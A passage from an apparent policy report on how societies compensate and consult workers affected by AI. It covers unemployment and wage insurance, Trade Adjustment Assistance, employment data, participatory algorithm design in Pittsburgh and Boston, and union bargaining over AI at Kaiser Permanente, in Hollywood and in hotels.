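In most American states, unemployment insurance pays roughly half of a worker's previous wage, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks. That adds up to about a quarter of a year's pay, less than a fifth of what the men in the study lost even when unemployment was low. Davis and von Wachter report that Germany's longer-lasting benefits also replace only a modest share of the loss. Unemployment insurance stops when a worker takes a new job, even if it pays much less, and most of the long-term loss comes after that point.

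Congress created a more generous programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Like AI, freer trade lowers prices for many people but eliminates some workers' jobs, so the programme is a useful test of whether a government will compensate them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes how the programme worked. A group of workers, or a union, employer or state agency acting for them, petitioned the Department of Labor, which investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Workers who qualified could get free training. Once their unemployment insurance ran out, they could also get weekly payments while they trained, for up to 130 weeks in all. People aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could get wage insurance, which paid half the difference between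 their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. In the 2021 fiscal year, 51 per cent of participants received training and 11 per cent received wage insurance.

An early evaluation of the programme, published by the research firm Mathematica in 2012, found that participants earned less over four years than similar unemployed workers, partly because training kept them out of work. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison by using differences between the investigators who ruled on petitions. Some approved more than others, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on which investigator it happened to get. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end.

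Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive later studied wage insurance by comparing workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the programme appeared to pay for itself.

The Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme has lapsed: new groups of service workers, such as call-centre agents, lost access in July 2021, and the government has not been able to approve any new group since July 2022. According to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025), 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting by March 2025 for investigations that the law no longer allowed. The Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill drafted in March, would let workers file petitions again.

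Congress had usually renewed the programme alongside laws that expanded trade, which let supporters of displaced workers demand renewal in exchange for their votes. Companies don't need a vote in Congress to adopt AI, so it may be harder to win a similar programme for the people it displaces.

### What AI has done to employment so far

AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a study of how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk, but the researchers found a broadly stable labour market.

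Payroll records up to June 2026 also show no widespread displacement. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. After November 2022, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI and by about 6 per cent overall.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The youngest workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall among them barely changes the total.

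This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. The two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Higher interest rates probably don't explain all of it, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. AI is probably part of the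 cause, but its share is uncertain.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US, suggests that the problem could extend beyond the youngest workers. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". They treat AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

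The 1.5 million figure is the difference between about 31.9 million actual jobs and a projected 33.4 million, so it is very sensitive to the projection. If the projection were 2 per cent too high, the gap would be only about 0.8 million. In May, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, had used a figure twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which looked at five office-based industries. Levanon argues that the right comparison is with employment if generative AI had never arrived, which is sensible, but nobody can observe what that employment would have been.

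### People who were never hired

A worker who loses her job to a chatbot can claim unemployment insurance. Someone the company would have hired if not for the chatbot usually doesn't know that she has lost anything. She may see fewer vacancies or get no replies, but she can't tell whether the reason is a chatbot, a stronger applicant or a bad year. American unemployment insurance normally requires a recent job, so a graduate looking for her first one gets nothing. The company doesn't have to give notice either, because it hasn't laid anyone off.

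A worker's loss can last for years. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* cites findings that people who enter the labour market in a recession have persistently lower earnings. Palmer (2026) writes in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that AI has made finding work as hard as in a major recession for some recent graduates, especially in computer science. Customer service jobs also matter to people without degrees. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck described customer service as one of the "gateway" jobs from which workers move into better-paid ones.

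Even a government that wanted to compensate these people would struggle to find them. Suppose 150 of the company's agents leave in a year and the chatbot takes over their work. If 3,000 people would have applied for those jobs, each had on average a 1 in 20 chance of getting one, and nobody can know which 150 would have succeeded. If each job was worth $20,000 more than its holder's next best option, the total loss is $3 million. The government could pay all 3,000 people $1,000 each, but the 150 who would have got the jobs would still be $19,000 short. It couldn't easily find the 3,000 either, because the company never advertised the jobs.

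A computer model illustrates how AI can cost people work with or without layoffs. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated 300 people and 25 firms, with AI systems applying for the same positions as people. A firm replaces a worker with a capable AI system if the saving over 12 periods is greater than the cost of firing her:

12 × (w − c) > F

Here w is the worker's wage, c is the cost of the AI system per period, and F is the cost of firing. If the wage is 1 and F is 2, an AI system that costs 0.7 saves 3.6 in total, which is more than F, so the firm replaces the worker. One that costs 0.9 saves 1.2, which is less than F, so the firm keeps her.

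When AI cost 70 per cent of a human wage, 12.2 fewer people had work at the end of an average run. Fofanah then made firing so expensive that firms stopped doing it. Reduced hiring still left 5.0 fewer people in work, so layoffs accounted for the other 7.2. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, yet 27.7 fewer people had work, because firms filled many vacancies with AI systems and expanded less than they did when AI was cheap.

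These numbers don't predict what will happen in a real labour market, because wages can't adjust in the model and the results depend heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. But the case with no dismissals shows how a severance law could protect every employee and still not help the people who lose work.

### Whom the proposals would reach

Wage insurance covers part of the pay a worker loses by taking a lower-paid job, which unemployment insurance doesn't, but the old American version paid little. A worker whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 would have received $5,000 a year for two years, or about 18 per cent of a $56,000 loss. An accountant whose pay fell from $80,000 to $50,000 would have reached the $10,000 cap in eight months. Congress could raise the cap and drop the age limit, but wage insurance would still pay nothing to someone who hadn't found a job.

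Unions and their allies have made stronger unemployment insurance a high priority. It was the subject of the first brief in a series on AI and workers that also includes the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. Higher payments would help workers who are laid off for any reason. To help people who were never hired, a government would also have to support jobseekers without a recent work history, as some countries already do.

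Congress could instead revive Trade Adjustment Assistance and extend it to AI. Officials would then have to decide whether AI had "contributed importantly" to each layoff. This would be harder than judging the effect of trade, where they could check whether imports had risen or a factory had moved abroad. A company might buy general-purpose AI software and cut its staff a year later for several reasons at once. A programme that covered people regardless of why they lost their jobs would miss fewer of them, but taxpayers would also be covering losses that AI didn't cause.

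A government could also tax AI revenue, or buy shares in AI companies on the public's behalf, and pay every resident an equal amount. This would reach people who were never hired, and nobody would have to identify them. But $100 billion a year would give each of 340 million residents only about $290, compared with about $67,000 each if it were divided among 1.5 million people who had missed out on a job.

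Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather use the revenue to create jobs in areas such as caregiving, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report that he puts full employment ahead of cash payments, partly because workers with several offers can demand better pay. Anyone could apply for these jobs, so Sperling's plan seems the most promising for people who don't know why nobody hired them, although a job as a carer may be a poor substitute for a career in accounting.

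*The First-Rung Problem (2026)* proposes a tax on AI and a requirement that employers preserve career ladders. Such a requirement could keep entry-level jobs open, but employers would have to pay people for work that AI could do more cheaply. Economists who prefer to redistribute through taxes want to avoid that cost.

The proposals would help four people in the chatbot example very differently:

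| Proposal | Laid off, then takes a lower-paid job | Laid off and finds no work | Never hired | Loses her job in Manila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment insurance | Payments until the new job starts | Payments for a limited time | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Wage insurance | Part of the difference in pay | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance extended to AI | Training or wage insurance, if AI contributed | Training and income support, if AI contributed | Nothing | Nothing |
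| Equal payments from AI revenue | The same small sum as everyone else | The same small sum | The same small sum | Nothing |
| Publicly funded jobs | A job, if it pays better than the new one | A job | A job | Nothing |

The agent in Manila gets nothing in any row because each programme serves people in the United States.

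## Does consulting affected people change the design?

Workers who can't expect compensation afterwards have more reason to want a say beforehand. But a company can consult its workers and then build what it had already planned. Researchers can tell whether consultation made a difference only by comparing the finished system with the one the designers would have built without it, and they have rarely done so. The most detailed evidence comes from a charity that let people vote on how to share out food, and from a city that asked thousands of people about school hours and then had to withdraw its plan.

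### Voting on who gets the food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from donors such as grocery shops and passes it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A staff dispatcher chooses who receives each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day one dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had chosen recently, and 20 per cent of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save dispatchers time and spread the food more evenly.

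Someone had to decide how the algorithm should weigh distance against need. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers some driving but tends to favour places that need it less. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe working on this for a year with 23 people connected to the charity: three staff, eight people from organisations that received food, six volunteers and six people who worked for donors.

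Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which of the two should get a donation. One might be ten minutes away in an area with little poverty, and the other half an hour away in a much poorer one. A program then estimated how much the participant cared about each factor, such as travel time, poverty and the number of weeks since the organisation last received food. The result was a personal scoring rule:

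score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the organisation, and each β is the weight this participant gives it. Fifteen participants also wrote a rule by hand, and ten of them then picked the version the program had learned as the one that represented them better. One member of staff had favoured poorer areas in her written rule but gave travel time more weight when she chose between particular organisations. She kept the learned version because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. The values a team recorded for her might therefore have depended heavily on which method it used.

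When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The models then vote:

points(r) = Σ v(i) × [m − k(i, r)]

Here m is the number of organisations, k(i, r) is the position in which participant i's model ranks organisation r, and v(i) is the number of votes that participant has. The participants helped set the votes. All but one of those asked thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave the staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes, five times as many as someone from a recipient organisation.

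The staff could not outvote everyone else combined, but they needed only one other group to agree with them. Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, one further away or one across the city. The staff's models rank the pantries in that order, and everyone else's models rank them in reverse. The distant pantry wins with 108 points, against 100 for the middle one and 92 for the nearby one. If the donors' models ranked the pantries as the staff's did, the nearby pantry would beat the distant one by 114 points to 86.

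Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated in 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
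| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, but Lee and colleagues had not yet tried it in the field, so no volunteer had driven these routes. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* describes ongoing work to extend the method to more places.

It is less clear that participation produced the improvement. Choosing organisations at random gave an inequality score of 32, which was more equal than the result from the participants' algorithm. Much of the gain in equality may therefore have come from no longer relying on a dispatcher's memory, which the staff could have achieved with their own algorithm. A better test would give the staff all 100 votes and rerun the same donations. The staff cared much more about travel time and the date of the last donation than about anything else, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally.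 A staff-only algorithm would therefore probably send less food to poor areas, but Lee and colleagues compared the participants' algorithm only with the dispatchers and with random choice.

The charity's staff did learn from the participation process. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but many didn't. One employee realised that she had got the wrong impression from complaints, because "you end up hearing from the people who care". Staff also found that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones.

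In interviews, participants said that the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. Her answer suggests that participants weren't just being polite. Still, the interviewers had built the system themselves, and eight of the original 23 participants had dropped out by the end.

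Nobody asked the participants whether the charity should use an algorithm. The researchers chose the factors, drawing on earlier interviews, and proposed the voting rule. The people who eat the food had the most at stake but took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke on their behalf instead, and had 24 of the 100 votes.

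### School start times in Boston

Boston consulted far more people than Lee and colleagues did, yet they cite the city as a place where designers failed to consider a community's needs. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that the city's 17 meetings and other outreach involved about 10,000 students, relatives and staff.

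Since 1990 most of the city's public schools had started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, which let one bus serve up to three schools each morning. Officials had meant to rotate the times every five years but never did. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although early starts deprive teenagers of sleep. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) also reports that young children tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods, and that poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

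The three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an algorithm to choose better school start times. The school district had surveyed families and staff about which times they wanted. Most liked a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Each small rise in overall satisfaction could also cost tens of millions of dollars in extra buses, and schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. Officials therefore relied on broader goals that had emerged from the consultation. They wanted fewer high schools to start before 8:00 and fewer young children to finish after 4:00. They also wanted to give priority to schools with many special-needs students and to move money from buses to classrooms, without favouring one group over another.

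The algorithm started with a set of times, changed the times of a few schools at once, kept any change that improved the weighted total of these goals, and repeated this until it found no more improvements. Officials looked at many schedules produced with different weights. In the one they chose, only 6 per cent of high school students would start before 8:00, and the share of young children finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33 to 15 per cent. About 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old times, that was the most common slot only for white students, 39 per cent of whom started then.

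But if high schools start later and the city doesn't buy more buses, other schools have to start earlier. The plan changed 84 per cent of start times, some from 9:30 to 7:15. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes the family of a three-year-old at the Henderson School, which was to move from 8:30 to 7:15. Schools that started earlier would also have finished earlier, so parents would have had to pay for more hours of childcare. WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* reports that one father said a 2 o'clock finish would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work.

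Over 8,000 people signed a petition against Boston's new school start times, and parents filled a school committee meeting with signs such as "Families over algorithms". The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule on 22 December, 15 days after families first saw it. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that the changes had disrupted families more "than we intended".

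The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, where many families already had good start times. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility and would find the new times harder to manage. For example, a parent with a fixed shift loses more from a 7:15 start than one who can work from home. The plan divided the good times equally between racial groups but did not account for how much the bad times would harm each family.

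The consultation shaped the design by supplying its goals. But officials had asked people about goals and preferred times without clearly explaining what the changes would mean for their own children. A mother could support more sleep for teenagers and then learn that her six-year-old had to be at school at 7:15. Keeping families' routines intact wasn't one of the goals, so the algorithm could meet the officials' goals while disrupting mornings across most of the city.

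Goodman argues in The Regulatory Review that the city should have shown people draft schedules and let them experiment with the model. She expects they would have asked for fewer changes, and accepts that this would have left the times less equal. Joichi Ito, then also at MIT, thought most people would have supported the plan if they had understood its aims. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, Bertsimas later said that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". Showing drafts would almost certainly have brought out the objections sooner. It is harder to say whether it would have led to a better schedule, because the old times, which the protests preserved, were bad for many poorer teenagers, who weren't the people filling the meeting.

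The district kept the bus routes that the same team had designed. Bertsimas and colleagues had found a way to run the service with 530 buses instead of 650, but the district removed only 50 in the first year to make the change easier. Average journeys stayed at about 23 minutes, and the city saved up to $5 million a year. So despite the signs, families seem to have objected more to what they stood to lose than to the use of an algorithm.

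### What people usually get to decide

Both projects gave people influence over the goals or the weights, which is unusual. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers whose authors had used participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of those authors. This is what participants could affect, and how far they were involved:

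| | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface, such as how the system explains its results | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model, the factors it uses, its objective or its decision threshold | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |

Nearly all the projects would have let the agents in the chatbot example comment on the layout of the screen, but only one in ten would have let them discuss the threshold that decides how many of them keep their jobs. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One researcher in industry told Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and added that this was better than nothing. Others said they had wanted to do more but lacked time, money or permission. One regretted starting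 with the people who were easiest to contact, which left out those the project most wanted to help.

Elmqvist and colleagues describe another 2023 review, by Corbett and others, which similarly found that most projects inform or consult people and few share decisions with them. They also describe a more encouraging project, in which people without formal training helped build translation systems for over 30 African languages. The participants clearly affected what got built, because the project depended on the data they produced. But they stood to gain from a system in their own language, so their interests largely matched the designers'.

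Academic researchers are probably more interested in participation than most companies are. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, the United Nations and campaign groups, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the 29 organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift some decision-making power to them, but only 11 per cent of the practitioners gave this as a reason for doing it. Many more mentioned understanding people's needs (58 per cent) or making the product easier to use (48 per cent).

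In the same survey, 32 per cent of practitioners said that their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11 per cent had involved any of these indirect stakeholders. That is about 42 and 14 practitioners, so at least two thirds of those who said their system affected non-users had not involved any. The gap was wider for the general public, at 28 per cent and 4 per cent.

In nearly all the interviews, practitioners said that managers or clients had set the system's objective before anyone outside was involved. Most consultation came later, when there was a prototype to test. Almost half also said it was hard to get colleagues to act on what they had learned. One practitioner had felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". This person had also warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group, and found that they cared only about bad publicity.

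Kallina and colleagues recruited most of their sample through a website for paid survey participants and the rest through social media, so their percentages may not hold for the whole industry. But the interviewees had volunteered to talk about involving stakeholders, which people with no interest in the subject were unlikely to do, so practice elsewhere is probably no better.

Designers who want to act on people's ideas can find it difficult. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the public used Lego, modelling clay and magazine cuttings to make 14 models of AI agents they could imagine in their communities. Experts from government and industry then discussed whether such agents were feasible. Schneiders and colleagues don't report that any of the ideas changed a working system, and they name turning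 the models into software as one of their main problems. The charity's method avoided this problem because people's choices went straight into the algorithm, but it worked only for a question that the researchers had already reduced to a few factors.

### Did the consultation make the difference?

These reviews show what kind of participation designers offered people, which is easier to count than what changed as a result. A team may consult people about an interface and redesign it completely, or ask them about the system's purpose and ignore the answers. Few projects have a comparison group. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution had one, a second model trained on the company's own rules.

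Published cases may also be the more successful ones. A team whose participants hated its system has less reason to write a paper about it, and a company has good reasons to keep such a result private. But a designer who drops a bad idea after one conversation with a call-centre agent is unlikely to write a paper either, so the literature could be missing some of the cases in which consultation had the most effect.

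A company with 20 call centres could test fairly cheaply whether consulting agents changes the design. It would write down the threshold it planned to use at each centre, consult the agents at ten centres chosen at random, and then see how far the thresholds moved at all 20. If they moved as much at the other ten, the consultation probably made no difference. The company could also track the agents' pay and jobs for a year, because a design can change without making them better off.

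None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, but this is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues chose them. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, and a project whose participants rejected AI at the outset might have had no system to describe. Three of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed came closest to allowing this. They used outsiders' views to check whether an objective set by managers was worth pursuing, though the managers still made the decision.

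Boston's families stopped a plan even though nobody had offered them that choice. They could fill a public meeting and vote against the mayor, for whom the dispute had become one of the worst crises of his time in office. The agents in Manila can't put the same pressure on the company, because they can't vote in Chicago and the company doesn't have to hold a meeting.

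## Does bargaining over AI at work change the outcome?

Boston's families could punish the mayor for ignoring them. Unionized workers have similar power over their employer because they can strike, and can take it to arbitration if it breaks their contract. Unions have begun to use this power in negotiations over AI. In a few workplaces they have clearly changed what the employer did, while in others they have mainly won a right to meetings.

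### The talks at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente is a not-for-profit American organisation that insures 12.9 million people and runs the hospitals and clinics that treat them. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of its employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. In 2025 the two sides negotiated an agreement on AI while three researchers watched. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the talks and their result.

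Thomas Kochan, the lead author, had advised both sides before the talks. In late 2024 he suggested that they set up a special group on AI and that workers take part in four stages: defining the problem, designing the technology, training staff, and helping people whose jobs change. Once the talks began, the researchers only observed, although Kochan repeated his presentation at both sides' request. They did not attend management's private meetings. Kaiser and the Alliance could read a draft of the report and suggest changes. Kochan and colleagues disclose all this, but readers should take it into account when judging their description of the agreement as a "landmark".

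Conditions at Kaiser were also unusually good. Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997, and one of its first results was an agreement protecting workers from layoffs during restructuring or technological change. More than 3,500 "unit-based teams" of frontline workers, managers and often doctors already meet to improve how their departments work.

Seventeen representatives from each side met six times between May and August 2025, for over 150 hours. They disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to start at "inception", when someone first defines the problem that a new tool might solve. Managers agreed that early involvement could help, but some thought the earliest realistic point was when planning to introduce a tool began. They pointed out that many parts of Kaiser buy technology separately and that purchases are often confidential.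 One manager feared many grievances, because ideas for using AI come from many places and nobody could say when each one had begun.

For example, once the customer-service company has bought a chatbot, its agents can still argue about the threshold, but it is too late to argue for a drafting tool instead.

Managers' most frequent concern was delay. They said Kaiser had to adopt AI quickly to stay competitive, slow decisions could harm patients, and busy union representatives might struggle to assess unfamiliar technology in time. Union members replied that leaving workers out also causes delays. They described tools that Kaiser had bought or introduced before staff could comment, and argued that staff would have spotted their faults earlier. Managers accepted that moving too fast could mean costly rework.

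The unions' reply is convincing for a tool that nurses have to use every day, since the tool will fail if they work around it. The reply is weaker for a system that replaces staff, because the employer no longer needs their cooperation.

### What Kaiser agreed to do

The two sides settled on a national task force with five members from the unions and five from management. Kaiser will tell the task force about planned technology that affects two or more regions, and the members will discuss those plans and make recommendations. The unit-based teams will get training so they can suggest uses for AI themselves.

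The task force has no veto, so Kaiser keeps the final decision about what to buy and how to use it. Under Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), employees' input "will be incorporated" at stages that "may include" identifying the problem. The unions therefore got this early stage into the agreement, but not a firm right to take part in it. Kaiser must also tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but workers can pursue disputes over this only through their local contracts. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the statement of shared values sets no clear, enforceable limits.

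The agreement refers to the existing job security agreement rather than adding new protection against layoffs, and Kochan and colleagues think this is why the group said so little about job losses. So the protection that matters most to a worker whom AI could replace came from bargaining long before anyone at Kaiser worried about chatbots. That protection may also have made the talks calmer, since people can discuss a new tool more openly when it doesn't threaten their jobs.

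### Whether the AI terms survived

Both sides approved the AI terms in August 2025 but could not agree on pay. The Alliance's unions went on strike for five days in October. Early in 2026 one of them held a strike in California and Hawaii that lasted four weeks according to Kochan and colleagues, or five according to Kaiser. Holmes and Peasnall (2026) told staff in *Alliance union agreements ratified* that Kaiser decided in January to move the unresolved topics from the national talks to local ones. The unions eventually accepted the 21.5 per cent raise that Kaiser had first offered in October.

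By 16 April 2026, members had ratified 52 local agreements covering more than 61,000 employees, according to Maui Now's *Kaiser Permanente reports Alliance Unions ratify new contracts to deliver wage increases*. The AI terms remained, but with less protection than pay. OFNHP (2026), an Alliance union in Oregon, told its members that "mandatory" subjects such as wages and working conditions would move into local contracts, where workers can file grievances. The commitment on AI went into a separate Partnership Addendum for "permissive" subjects. American employers must negotiate over mandatory subjects but can decline to discuss permissive ones, so Kaiser could probably refuse to renew the task force when the addendum expires.

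Kaiser had 120 days from ratification, until about the middle of August, to set up the task force. Kochan and colleagues published their report in July, too early to show whether the task force had changed any AI system. The case is good evidence that an employer and its unions can agree on a process even during a bitter dispute over pay, but not yet that the process protects anyone.

### Making replacement less profitable

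Hollywood's screenwriters won their first AI terms in 2023, after a strike that lasted 148 days according to Rutgers SMLR, a school of labour relations. Their union, the WGA, lists the terms in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Studios can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers when material they receive came from it. AI can't count as a writer. If a studio gives someone a script written by AI, it must treat that person as the first writer and can't pay them only the fee for a rewrite.

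Suppose an original script costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000. Without the last rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft almost for free, hire a writer to fix it, and save $60,000. The rule eliminates that saving, which was the main financial reason to use AI drafts in this way, so the writers didn't need to forbid the drafts or join a committee that approves them.

The union later met every major studio to discuss AI. Written By, its magazine, reported in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of studios using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to work on AI-generated material. This is consistent with the rule working, but studios had other reasons for caution, such as the quality of AI-written scripts, and might not have told the union everything. The rule also can't make studios commission more work. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the WGA says a shrinking industry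 has reduced the number of writing jobs.

The 2026 talks were much quieter and took about three weeks (Fortune, 2026). The writers kept their 2023 terms, and studios now have to notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay them. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) called the contract "fairly light" on AI. The union's priority was its health fund, which should receive at least $321 million in extra contributions. Actors ratified a four-year contract in June. Their leaders say it protects them against synthetic performers, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026).

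### Housekeepers, bartenders and a phone app

Hotel unions have more experience using their technology clauses. Marriott gave its housekeepers an app that told them which room to clean next, and they ended up pushing heavy carts back and forth between floors. After a 2018 strike partly over such technology, they won 165 days' notice of new systems, according to Fortune.

Their union, UNITE HERE, negotiates a general duty for employers to give notice, share information and bargain whenever they want to introduce technology that replaces or changes work. It chose this over negotiating about one device at a time. Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, calls the strategy "bargaining to bargain". Aramayo (2025), in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, told the US Senate that such terms covered over two thirds of the union's members and had led to around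 100 agreements on particular technologies. In several cases the union had to strike, or threaten to, before the employer accepted them.

Some of these agreements changed how people work. The union asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their assignments. One had to switch floors four times while cleaning 11 rooms. Others were assigned all the rooms of departing guests, which are the hardest to clean, at the start of a shift. The union used its bargaining rights to make the software's room order a recommendation instead of a requirement, and in Las Vegas housekeepers won back the right to plan their own rounds. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending work they were still doing. According to Harrison, they then won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history, and the machines became unprofitable for the casinos.

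Las Vegas unions have also bargained over displacement. Under a 2023 agreement, Caesars Entertainment must give six months' notice before introducing AI or robots and offer affected workers retraining, severance and continued benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023). Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers* puts the severance at $2,000 for each year worked. Someone with ten years' service would get $20,000, a little over a third of the $56,000 she might lose if displaced from a long-held $40,000 job. That is still more than most displaced Americans can expect from their employer.

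Severance also affects whether an employer automates. If a machine saves $15,000 a year after its own costs, paying $20,000 to the worker it replaces uses up the first 16 months of savings. This might stop an employer from buying a machine that barely pays for itself, but not one that saves a lot.

The union's leader in Las Vegas told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the union invokes the technology terms "multiple times every month" (*Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*). Most of this evidence comes from the union and its supporters, who have little reason to publicise cases where bargaining achieved nothing. The arbitration awards are stronger evidence because an outside arbitrator ruled against the casinos.

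Hotel workers in New York have also gained more say over new technology. Their union, the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, explains in *Enhanced job security* that employers used to have the right to introduce it on their own. Under a contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2034, employers have to give 120 days' notice and bargain first.

### Employers who refuse to bargain

Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, reports that unions in several industries in British Columbia met flat refusals when they tried to bargain over AI. The staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology proposed adding AI to the contract's existing terms on technological change, setting up a joint committee, and requiring disclosure of AI surveillance and human review of any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. The institute's vice-president replied that AI was changing too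 fast for the two sides to agree on wording. The union dropped the proposals because AI wasn't among its top priorities, and ratified a contract without them in May. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, and their union says the employer would not discuss it.

Rapid change is a good reason to avoid rules about particular products, but not to refuse a committee or a notice period, since those work the same way whatever the technology. Film crews in British Columbia have a contract that requires employers to consult the union before using an AI tool. Some of its wording dates from 2023, and the crews' representative says that it "holds up", although it needs updating.

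A law could help where unions are too weak to insist on being consulted. Unions have asked British Columbia to require employers to consult them about AI. Employers could still introduce AI, but they would have to consider alternatives and negotiate measures such as severance pay (The Tyee, 2025). In the United States, an employer's duty to bargain over AI depends largely on its motive. It has to negotiate if it simply wants to cut labour costs, but not if it is changing the direction of its business, even if many people lose their jobs. A company that buys a chatbot could plausibly say it is doing both.

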